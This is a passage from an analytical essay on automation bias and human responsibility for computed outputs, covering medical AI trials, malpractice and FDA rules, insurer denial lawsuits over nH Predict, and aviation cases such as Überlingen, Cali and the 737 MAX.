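Haste probably makes automation bias worse, but the military experiments give little evidence of how much. Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds raised switching by about three percentage points. Those rounds included both time limits and hidden features, and they always came last, so the effect of the time limits alone is unclear.

There is even less evidence here about workload. Douer and Meyer limited their students to blocks of 50 decisions so that fatigue would not affect the results, whereas a targeting officer may work through a night shift. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on medical second opinions from AI, describes a trial in which physicians who used the language model GPT-4 to plan patients' care scored higher but took longer. A headquarters that adopts software only to save time may lose the gain in performance.

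People trained to evaluate AI output critically can still be misled by it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included critical evaluation of its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half of the physicians received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. After adjustment, their diagnostic scores were 14 percentage points lower than the other group's. If the whole loss came from those three cases, it averaged about 28 points in each. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have reduced the effect of the errors without eliminating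 it.

Long experience seems to offer more protection against AI errors, although the evidence is mixed. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed brain scans with and without AI markings, some of which marked aneurysms that did not exist. Inexperienced readers rated the scans with these false markings as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. In the mammography study, however, very experienced radiologists still misread most of the wrongly labelled images.

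Explanations are a popular remedy, but they can backfire. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Another study found that explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, found a similar problem with citations. They built CORA, a language model that looks up medical sources and cites them. Forty-six physicians answered questions about skin disease, saw CORA's answers and sources, and could then revise their own answers.

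When CORA was wrong and the physician's first answer was right, physicians who thought none of the citations supported CORA kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases. When at least one citation seemed supportive, they kept it in only 8 of 23. The samples are small, and the researchers did not assign supportive citations at random, so the questions that had them may have been harder. Still, an intelligence report attached to a wrong target label could plausibly lead an officer to abandon a correct judgement in the same way.

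The physicians had written down their own answer before they saw CORA's, as had the cadets and the people in the drone simulation. Recording a first view evidently does not stop people from abandoning it. None of these three studies included a group that saw the advice first, so they cannot show whether recording a first view reduces errors, though it does let researchers see what the software changed. *AI Consilium* cites a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnosis both as a first opinion and as a second.

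A warning about the particular case may work better than general advice to be careful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a 2026 trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians received ChatGPT's recommendations on six cases. Three of the recommendations were seriously wrong. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, but because they received both aids together, it is unclear which one helped. The light is also computed, and it could be green for a bad recommendation if the other models made the same mistake.

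### When the pair beats either alone

People can make better decisions with software's help and still be less accurate than the software alone. With CORA's help, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones. But the counts that Chanda and colleagues report imply that CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5 per cent. The physicians kept 31 right answers when CORA was wrong, but did not adopt 61 right answers that it gave them.

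Other medical trials have found much the same. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested physicians with GPT-4, now an old model. *AI Consilium* reports that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well by itself. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians with AI did better than physicians with conventional resources, but not clearly better than the AI alone.

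In Tel Aviv, equally strong pairs of a student and the system did perform better than either member alone, with a joint sensitivity of 2.6 against 2.3, or roughly being right 90 rather than 87 per cent of the time. The student and the system each had separate information about the item, so one could be right when the other was wrong. An officer can make a similar contribution only by using evidence that the software did not use, such as that morning's video. But if the software is usually much more accurate, the officer will improve its results only by overruling it rarely, when the separate evidence is strong.

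## The physician's duty when software recommends a treatment

A physician choosing a treatment, much like the officer, weighs expected harm against expected benefit, often using figures from software. For example, an operation might carry a 2 per cent risk of death, while the disease kills 10 per cent of similar patients who do not have the operation.

But in surgery the same person bears the risk and gets the benefit, and can refuse. A violinist may turn down an operation that would probably add years of life because they might lose the use of a hand, and the surgeon has to respect that choice. The patient therefore decides how much harm a given benefit is worth, which the value *p* in the targeting formula could not settle. The civilians in the four-storey building gain nothing from the strike, and nobody asks for their consent. When a patient is unconscious and cannot consent, the physician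 still acts for that patient's benefit. Medicine is a better guide to how a responsible person should use a computed output than to how much harm that person may accept.

### Following or rejecting the software

In the United States, a patient who sues for malpractice generally has to prove that the physician fell below the standard of care and that this caused an injury. The standard is roughly what a reasonably competent physician in the same field would have done in the circumstances. Like the reasonable commander standard, it applies to the decision as it looked at the time. Courts have decided few cases about AI advice, so lawyers mostly reason from these general rules.

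In "Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence" (2019), Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen argue that a physician's liability depends on whether the software recommended standard care. Suppose the usual dose of a cancer drug is 100 milligrams, and the physician is choosing between that and 150. The output is "right" if it recommends the better dose for this patient.

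| Output | Physician | Result | If the output was the standard dose | If the output was the unusual dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Follows it | No injury | No liability | No liability |
| Right | Rejects it | Injury | Liability likely | Liability unlikely |
| Wrong | Follows it | Injury | Liability unlikely | Liability likely |
| Wrong | Rejects it | No injury | No liability | No liability |

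In two of the four cases the patient has no injury to sue over, even if the physician was careless. In the other two, liability depends on which dose the physician gave. A physician who gave 100 milligrams has a good defence, whether or not the software recommended that dose. One who gave 150 risks liability, and the software's recommendation is a weak excuse for a dose that colleagues would have questioned.

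However, giving the standard dose does not always protect a physician from liability. If the patient's chart shows failing kidneys and a competent physician would have lowered the dose, giving the usual 100 milligrams can be negligent even though the software recommended it. A physician can also justify an unusual dose with good clinical reasons.

These rules encourage caution. Gerke told Medical Economics (2025) that for now AI is safest "as a confirmatory tool rather than a replacement for judgment". That is sound legal advice, but a physician who follows it will ignore the software whenever it departs from usual practice, even when an unusual dose it recommended would have saved the patient. Gerke expects the legal position to shift as the tools improve and more physicians use them. Once most radiologists use a program to look for brain bleeds, working without one might fall below the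 standard of care.

### What mock jurors decide

American juries often decide whether a physician was negligent, and they may not reason as the table predicts. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2020) tested this on a nationally representative sample of 2,000 US adults. Each participant read one of four stories in which an AI system recommended standard or non-standard care and the physician accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every story, and participants then judged the physician's liability.

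Physicians who accepted the AI's recommendation of standard care fared better than those who rejected it, as the table predicts. But physicians who rejected a recommendation of non-standard care and gave standard care instead got no similar protection. Participants seem to have treated the AI's recommendation as some evidence of what was reasonable, alongside usual practice. Stremitzer told Relias Media that the results count against the common view that liability law will discourage the use of AI. He still advised doctors to reject a recommendation if they strongly believe it is wrong.

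Michael Bernstein and colleagues studied a different mistake, a radiologist missing something on a scan. Their 2025 experiment had 1,334 participants, according to *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Xi and Shroff, 2025). Participants read about a patient suing a radiologist for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer. In some versions there was no AI, in others the AI had also missed the problem, and in others the AI had found it.

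In the brain bleed case, about 56 per cent of participants sided with the patient when there was no AI, and about 73 per cent did so when the AI had found the bleed. When the AI had also missed it, half sided with the patient. Medicine@Brown (2025) reports that this share fell to one-third when participants learned the system's false omission rate, the share of scans it clears that do contain a problem. A low rate probably makes the physician's miss look more excusable, since even a system that rarely misses a bleed had missed this one.

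As Bernstein pointed out in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), a radiologist could be worse off in court after overlooking something the AI found than after overlooking it without AI. Fear of this might lead radiologists to accept flags they would otherwise reject. Each false flag they accept could lead to another scan or treatment the patient does not need.

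A follow-up study in *Nature Health* in March 2026 suggests that the order of work also affects whether jurors blame the physician. In the case participants read, described in AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), a radiologist checking for a stroke missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Doctors then gave the patient a clot-dissolving drug, which made the bleeding worse and caused permanent injury. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75 per cent of mock jurors blamed the radiologist when the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's result, compared with 53 per cent when the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it.

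The patient in the story suffered the same injury with or without the second reading. Jurors apparently took the reading without AI as a sign that the radiologist had exercised real judgement. A hospital could therefore adopt double reading to protect itself in court without knowing whether it helps patients.

All these participants read short written stories. A real jury hears days of testimony, including from medical experts who disagree about the standard of care, and must reach a verdict together. Most malpractice claims end before a verdict, although lawyers settle them based partly on what they think a jury would do. The experiments are better evidence of which facts count against a physician than of how often patients would win.

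### The independent-review condition

American law also regulates the software itself, and one exemption depends on whether the physician can check its advice. In December 2016 Congress changed the definition of a medical device in the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under section 520(o)(1)(E), decision support software is not a device if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart trace.
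2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It is intended to let that professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them.

Software that fails any of these can still be sold, but it remains a device regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which may require evidence that the software is safe and works. Under the exemption, the government does not need to check the product first because the physician can check each recommendation.

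In guidance that does not bind courts or companies, the FDA explains how it interprets the four criteria. It replaced the 2022 version on 6 January 2026 and reissued the new one on 29 January with a minor correction. The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by stating what the software is for, which inputs it uses, how they built and tested it, and what is missing or unusual in the particular patient's data. It also recommends using plain language and showing the information that matters most to the decision first.

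The 2026 guidance is more lenient about software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list. The FDA still thinks such software fails the third criterion, but it will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This policy can now cover a program that recommends one antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms and history, but not one that also analyses laboratory signals to diagnose the infection.

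Time-critical decisions remain outside the exemption. The 2022 guidance dealt with them under the third criterion, and the new version moves them to the fourth. Faruq and Deoras (2026) explained the change in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, presented at an FDA webinar. The FDA reasons that a professional with an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, and that automation bias grows when people have no time to consider anything else. The fourth criterion makes more sense because an urgent recommendation is still a recommendation, but the physician loses the chance to check it.

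In the FDA's examples, a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease can avoid device regulation, but one that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours cannot. Software that suggests care for chronic back pain can also avoid it, but the same software for back pain after an accident is a device. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is also a device. The law firm Covington points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the agency has not changed its overall approach and still has not defined "time critical". A developer therefore can't be sure whether a program that predicts problems over the next week is a device.

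By this reasoning, an officer who has 20 seconds to approve a target is not reviewing anything independently, however much information is on the screen. The FDA allows software to be used under such time pressure, but it requires someone else to test the product beforehand because the user will have no time to catch its mistakes.

### Models whose reasoning nobody can inspect

Many modern systems compute their outputs using billions of numerical weights, and even their developers cannot trace why one patient got a particular recommendation. The FDA does not automatically exclude these systems. It lists machine learning among the methods a developer may describe, and says the same duty to provide background information applies however complex the software is.

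Two of its examples suggest where the limit is. In one, a program trained on 100,000 cases recommends what to do after a mammogram. It fails because the physician cannot see exactly which inputs it used, whether its test data were independent of its training data, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. In the other, a program uses published studies to rank treatments for depression. It fails because it does not provide the full reports or show which studies best match the patient.

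In both examples the developer could fix the problem by disclosing more. The mammogram program would still be the harder case, because a list of influential variables may be only a second program's approximation. The list might show that age and breast density mattered most, but not how the model combined them or whether it also used something irrelevant, such as which clinic did the scan.

If the "basis" for a recommendation means the medical reasons for a treatment, a physician can sometimes check it without understanding the model. Suppose a language model recommends a drug and cites a current guideline. The physician can read the guideline, compare it with the patient's chart and decide whether the drug is appropriate. How the model found the guideline hardly matters, but the physician also has to look for anything the model left out, such as an allergy.

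The physician cannot make this kind of check when the model has found a pattern that no guideline or study describes. The physician can learn how often the model has been right about similar patients, but not why it recommends this drug for this patient. A good track record may be an excellent reason to follow the advice, but it is still a reason to trust the model, and the fourth criterion covers software that physicians do not primarily rely on. On a fair reading, such a model fails the criterion and should go through device review, where regulators can examine its track record.

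The condition has another weakness, even for transparent software. It concerns what the developer intends the software to make possible, so a developer can meet it by supplying material that busy physicians never open. The material may also mislead physicians who do open it, as CORA's citations seem to have done.

### Laws that reserve a decision to a clinician

Some legislatures have more directly specified who must decide. California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, became law in September 2024 and covers health insurers' decisions about whether care is medically necessary. Under the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may deny or modify a request for care based on medical necessity.

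Insurers may still use software in the process, as Law360's *A Look At Calif.'s New AI Law For Health Insurers* explains, but it must not decide medical necessity. The professional must also decide each patient's case individually, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2024). The rule on who may decide applies to denials and changes, so the law is strictest about the decisions most likely to hurt the patient. A wrong denial can leave someone without treatment, whereas the insurer bears the cost of a wrong approval.

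A rule that a physician must decide is easy to satisfy on paper. In a lawsuit against the insurer Cigna, patients allege that its doctors used a system called PxDx to deny claims in batches, at about one per second. If so, a licensed physician made every denial but probably read none of the files. California requires an individual determination, which is meant to prevent this, but enforcing the requirement takes evidence of what the physician did. The Cigna case is still at an early stage. On 30 October 2026 the plaintiffs asked a California federal court to let them represent a class of 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*).

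### The nH Predict lawsuit

The most closely watched case of this kind concerns nH Predict, a program made by naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth. It compares a patient with about six million others in a database and forecasts how many days of care the patient will need after leaving hospital. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance business, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, his family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died.

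His estate and other patients sued in November 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth had used the program in place of physicians. The company denies this. It told The Minnesota Star Tribune in 2025 that only medical directors make coverage decisions and that staff use the program to help patients and their families plan care.

The evidence does not support the 90 per cent error rate that news reports often attribute to nH Predict. The complaint alleges that patients appealed only about 0.2 per cent of denials, and that about 90 per cent of those appealed were overturned. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The other 99,800 denials could have been mostly right or mostly wrong, because patients with the strongest cases may have been the most likely to appeal. The reversals are good evidence that the company wrongly denied care to some people, but they do not show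 what share of all denials were wrong.

Internal naviHealth documents give clearer evidence of who was deciding. The company's target for 2023 was to keep patients' stays within 1 per cent of the program's forecast, and staff who missed it risked discipline. For a forecast of 20 days, 1 per cent is about five hours. If the target applied to each patient, it left almost no room for clinical judgement. If it applied to an average across patients, staff could have extended one stay only by shortening another.

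The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed most of the claims in February 2025 (*Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025). The patients had private plans under Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, and federal law overrides most state claims about such plans. The same rule would probably keep SB 1120 from applying to these plans. The claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith survived. UnitedHealthcare had stated in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so a court can examine whether the company kept that promise.

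A dispute followed over which internal documents the patients could see. The court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued on 9 March, requires the company to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether it was designed to replace physicians' decisions. The company must also hand over material from its AI review board and the performance and disciplinary records of the staff who recommended how much care patients should get. It does not have to disclose the program's source code, data or rules. The order leaves open whether nH Predict was used to make coverage decisions.

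Withholding the source code may matter less than it seems, because the contract claims are about whether a physician made a decision after the program arrived at 19 days. The code could show how the program reached that figure, but staff targets, disciplinary records and the time medical directors spent on each file would be better evidence of whether a physician made a decision.

In its latest known ruling, on 1 September 2026, the court let UnitedHealth amend its answer to the lawsuit and gave the patients until 14 October to name their expert witnesses. The amendment adds a "filed-rate" defence, which generally prevents courts from awarding damages that would in effect change a price a regulator has approved. The patients had opposed it in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), arguing that it came more than a year after the deadline. In UnitedHealth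 Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed three days after the ruling, the company denied nearly all the allegations and noted that the court had not certified a class. No court has yet decided whether the program or a physician ended Lokken's coverage.

### Hospitals and manufacturers

An injured patient can often sue others besides the physician. American hospitals are generally liable for their employees' negligence, though many physicians who work in them are independent contractors. A hospital may also be negligent itself, for example if it installs a program without checking that it works for local patients, or gives radiologists too little time to question the program's flags. These duties resemble those of a commander who organises a headquarters. *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability* (2021) points out that the prospect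 of liability influences the hospitals that buy AI tools and the developers who create them, so these duties also affect which tools patients encounter.

It is harder to sue the manufacturer in the United States. American courts have disagreed about whether software is a "product" under product liability law. A manufacturer that properly warns the physician about a risk has usually met its duty to warn, and can argue that the physician's decision caused the injury. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) the Supreme Court also blocked most state-law claims against makers of devices that have passed the FDA's strictest form of review. Software exempt under section 520(o)(1)(E) is not a device, so its maker avoids that review but does not get that protection.

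The European Union is making such claims easier. Its revised Product Liability Directive extends the definition of a product to software, according to a European Parliament summary. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to update their laws, and the new rules cover products that go on the market from that date. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) made the start date one day earlier than in the original text.

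Under the directive, a patient does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The law firm Pinsent Masons says this strict liability will cover AI-based decision support tools, and that new disclosure duties will help claimants get evidence. When nobody can inspect the model, a patient may have no other way to learn what went wrong. Covington (2025) notes that compensation can now include psychological harm, and expects more claims.

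The patient still has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, although courts can presume either one when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A single wrong output may not be a defect. If the maker disclosed that a program misses one brain bleed in 100, a missed bleed could fall within that expected error rate. The patient would have a much stronger claim if the program missed one in 100 in tests but ten in 100 on older scanners, especially if the maker knew about the difference.

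The directive does not make physicians strictly liable. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made fault-based claims easier to bring, but the EU has withdrawn it, as Taylor Wessing's *New product liability risks for AI products* notes. A European patient injured by a wrong recommendation may therefore find it easier to sue the company that wrote the software than the physician who followed it.

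## The pilot's duty when automation gives an order

A physician may reject a computed output, and so may the officer in the invented case. Pilots may also reject most of what cockpit software proposes, but they must follow commands from an airliner's collision-avoidance system even when an air traffic controller tells them to do the opposite. The pilot remains legally responsible for the flight even when following those commands.

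### Final authority in the cockpit

In the United States, section 91.3 of the federal aviation regulations (eCFR, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*) makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the operation of the aircraft and the "final authority" on it. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may break the other flight rules as far as the emergency requires, but must send the regulator a written report if it asks for one.

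The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets global aviation standards, has a similar rule in Annex 2 to its founding convention. *Pilot in command (PIC)* quotes the rule, which makes the pilot in command responsible "whether manipulating the controls or not". A captain therefore answers for the flight path even when a copilot or an autopilot is operating the controls. The Wise Pilot's *Pilot-In-Command Responsibilities* reproduces ICAO wording under which the pilot also remains responsible for collision-avoidance manoeuvres.

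Another American rule, section 91.123, limits pilots' final authority. It requires them to follow a controller's clearance unless they obtain a new one, face an emergency or are responding to a collision-avoidance command.

### How the software computes a command

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) works independently of controllers on the ground. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes the method in *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a case study of the collision over Überlingen. Each aircraft's TCAS computer sends radio signals to the transponders of aircraft nearby and works out their distance, direction and altitude from the replies. It then calculates the time left until the two aircraft are closest, known as tau. In simplified form:

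*tau = distance ÷ closing speed*

Suppose two airliners above 20,000 feet approach each other at a combined 900 knots, or a quarter of a nautical mile per second. The collision avoidance system, TCAS, issues a warning when the estimated time to closest approach (tau) falls below 48 seconds, which at this speed is 12 nautical miles. If the aircraft are also too close in altitude, it issues a command at 35 seconds, or 8.75 nautical miles.

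After a warning, pilots should look for the other aircraft but not manoeuvre, because the traffic display is too imprecise to steer by. After a command to climb or descend, they should reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute within five seconds. They don't wait for a controller's permission, and they report the manoeuvre once they have time.

When both aircraft have the system, the two computers coordinate, so that one crew gets "climb" and the other "descend". At 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second, each aircraft moves about 750 feet in the 30 seconds that remain:

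*30 × 25 = 750 feet*

If two aircraft start at the same altitude and both crews obey the collision-avoidance system (TCAS), one climbs and the other descends, and they would pass about 1,500 feet apart. If one crew obeys and the other does the opposite of its command, both aircraft move 750 feet in the same direction and the vertical gap is still zero. TCAS keeps recalculating, and can order a faster climb or descent or reverse its first command.

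### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 was carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona. A Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, on courses that crossed at right angles.

One controller in Zurich was handling both flights, and also a delayed Airbus on a different screen and radio frequency. His colleague had gone to rest, a practice managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance technicians had taken the visual conflict alert and the main telephone system out of service. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger on his display and tried to call Zurich, but could not get through.

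Investigators reconstructed the last minute from flight recorders, radar and radio recordings.

| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warned both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The controller told the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS commanded the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeated his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS commanded the Boeing to descend faster |
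| 13 | The Boeing's crew reported their TCAS descent by radio |
| 8 | TCAS commanded the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet |

The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people aboard. A copilot on the Tupolev objected that the TCAS command was to climb, and was told that the controller was guiding them down. The controller did not know about either TCAS command and missed the Boeing crew's report. He also told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was on their right, when it was coming from the left.

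The crew's decision was not foolish given what they knew. A controller normally sees more traffic than a pilot does, and this one had spoken first and sounded sure. However, *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's accident investigation bureau (BFU), points out that the crew's decision did not account for the other aircraft, which had very probably received the opposite command at the same moment.

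The two crews also had different written guidance. The Tupolev's operations manual described controllers' instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision and TCAS as an additional instrument. The TCAS manufacturer's guide called the system a "backup" to air traffic control, although it also told pilots to follow a TCAS command that contradicted a controller. The Boeing operator's manual was based on clearer FAA guidance. According to the FAA, the investigators concluded that both crews had followed the procedures they had been trained in.

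On the Tupolev, it was unclear even who held the duty. The airline's documents named the commander in the left seat as pilot in command, while the national authority's rules gave that role to the instructor in the right seat. The BFU sided with the national authority. A rule that gives one person final authority is of limited use if the documents conflict about who that person is.

### How the rules changed

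A near-collision 17 months earlier had been a warning. In January 2001 a Japanese controller confused two flight numbers and told a Boeing 747 to descend when he meant another aircraft. TCAS then commanded the 747 to climb, but its crew kept descending towards a DC-10 that was obeying its own command to descend. The crews saw each other and swerved in time, but the sudden manoeuvre seriously injured nine people on the 747.

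Three months after Überlingen, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS commands whatever a controller says, unless doing so is too dangerous. ICAO's Council strengthened the procedures in March 2003, and the changes took effect that November. In its final report, the BFU asked for still clearer wording, stating that pilots should respond immediately unless this would endanger the aircraft, and should never manoeuvre opposite to the command.

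The BFU's exception is narrow. A pilot may have to refuse a descent because of a mountain below, and stall and ground-proximity warnings take priority over TCAS. But a pilot's own theory about where the other aircraft is going does not justify doing the opposite of the command.

Engineers also changed the software. Version 7.1, published in 2008, can reverse its commands in more of the cases where two aircraft are climbing or descending together. Pilots had sometimes followed the command "adjust vertical speed, adjust" in the wrong direction. The designers attributed some of these errors to the command itself, and version 7.1 replaced it with "level off, level off".

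### Why pilots can reasonably be required to obey

The case for obeying TCAS depends partly on how narrow its task is. It selects from a few vertical manoeuvres to prevent a collision in the next half-minute. Everyone involved wants to prevent that collision, so nobody has to weigh safety against another goal.

Safety analysts can also measure how well the system works. They replay or simulate thousands of encounters and calculate a risk ratio:

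*risk ratio = collisions with the system ÷ collisions without it*

In an invented example, 100 simulated encounters would end in a collision without TCAS. With TCAS, 18 of those collisions still happen and its commands cause two new ones, so the risk ratio is 20 ÷ 100, or 0.2. This ratio includes the harm that obeying TCAS can cause, which a count of prevented collisions would leave out. Analysts can repeat the calculation with crews who respond late or not at all, to test both the software and the rule that pilots must follow its commands.

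Pilots have a stronger reason to obey TCAS than users of most software have, because TCAS coordinates the instructions it gives to both aircraft. A physician who rejects a software recommendation does not usually make another physician's correct decision dangerous. But the Tupolev's crew made the Boeing's descent dangerous by not climbing as TCAS had instructed. Even a pilot with good judgement should therefore hesitate to improvise, since the other crew cannot know about it.

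Because of the exception for danger to the aircraft, the pilot must still judge whether a command is safe to follow. TCAS works from transponder and altitude data, but the pilot may know that an engine has failed. Engineers and regulators judged whether to trust the commands in general earlier, when engineers tested the system and regulators wrote the rule, and a pilot with 35 seconds could not repeat that work.

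### Cali and a duty divided among companies

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) issues commands for a clearly defined purpose. Other cockpit software depends on information from several companies, and the pilot may have no reason to notice where those companies' work is inconsistent.

On 20 December 1995, American Airlines Flight 965 was approaching Cali, Colombia, at night through a mountain valley. The crew had accepted a more direct approach and needed to enter a radio beacon called Rozo. Their chart identified Rozo by the letter R, so they typed R into the flight management computer. But in the computer's database, R stood for Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, more than 100 miles away. To select Rozo, they would have had to type its full name.

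The autopilot turned the aircraft towards Romeo as it descended. The crew noticed the turn and tried to correct it, but the correction took them into a mountain. The crash killed 159 of the 163 people on board. Colombian investigators mostly blamed the crew, who had not checked the route before accepting it and had continued the approach after losing track of their position. The investigators listed the mismatch between the chart and the database as a contributing factor.

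Jeppesen had supplied the chart and the navigation data, and Honeywell had made the computer. After settling claims by many of the families, American sued both companies for a share of the cost. In June 2000 a federal jury in Miami put 75 per cent of the fault on American, 17 per cent on Jeppesen and 8 per cent on Honeywell.

In 1999, a year before that verdict, the Eleventh Circuit issued the main appellate ruling in the Cali litigation, on the separate question of whether the pilots had committed wilful misconduct. A trial judge had held that they had, which would have lifted the treaty limit on what the airline owed to passengers' families. The Eleventh Circuit set the judge's decision aside because a jury could reasonably find that the pilots had not known how much danger they were in.

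The percentages divide a financial loss and do not affect the captain's authority. Jeppesen's and Honeywell's failures did not reduce the captain's duty to check where the aircraft was going. But the verdict contrasts with Elish's moral crumple zone, in which the nearest human takes all the blame, because the jury could find the crew mostly at fault and still make the companies that supplied the database and the computer pay.

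At Minab, too, information that looked consistent to its user contained an unresolved mismatch. An airline can sue its suppliers over such a mismatch far more easily than a bereaved family can sue over a strike.

### The Boeing 737 MAX and the assumed pilot

Boeing relied on the pilot in a different way when it designed the 737 MAX. The aircraft had a new function called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS used only one of the two such sensors, and a false reading could activate it repeatedly.

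Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise the movement as a familiar type of failure and counter it within about four seconds. On that assumption Boeing gave the failure a less serious hazard rating, and the rating helped to justify the single sensor. The logic resembles this calculation:

*chance of an accident = chance of a false activation × chance that the pilots fail to stop it*

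If a false activation occurs once in a million flights and pilots fail to stop it once in a thousand times, the chance of an accident is one in a billion per flight. If pilots instead fail half the time, the chance is 500 times higher, at one in two million, even though the sensor is equally reliable.

The crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019 killed 346 people. In both cases a false sensor reading had activated MCAS. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had not tested how pilots would respond when a failed sensor also set off several other alarms. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual either. A congressional investigation later found that, in a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond and had considered the result catastrophic.

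The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flying the same aircraft stopped the same malfunction with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. American investigators argued that the Ethiopian crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. They may be right, but a safety case depends on how often ordinary crews will succeed, and one successful crew is weak evidence of that.

Responsibility gradually shifted towards the manufacturer. Regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide, and Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare readings from both sensors and to let pilots overpower it. In January 2021 prosecutors charged the company with conspiring to defraud the United States by misleading FAA staff about MCAS. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it in compensation to airlines. Later that year it accepted liability for compensatory damages in lawsuits over the Ethiopian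 crash and agreed not to blame the pilots.

Prosecutors charged only one individual, a former technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him. In November 2025 a judge dismissed the criminal case against Boeing at the Justice Department's request. Boeing had paid a great deal by then.

### Europe's proposed rules for AI in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing AI rules that address some of the same problems. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) divides AI systems into four levels by the human's role in the work.

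| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Collects and analyses information without a link to a decision | Does not interact with it directly |
| 1 | Helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide | Makes the decision |
| 2 | Takes decisions or actions automatically in cooperation with a person | Oversees it |
| 3 | Carries out operations largely by itself | Intervenes little, or not at all, in real time |

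According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, Level 3 consists of Level 3A, in which a person can override the system, and Level 3B, in which nobody can. When EASA (2026) opened a consultation on Level 3 in June, it said the human might be somewhere else or not present at all.

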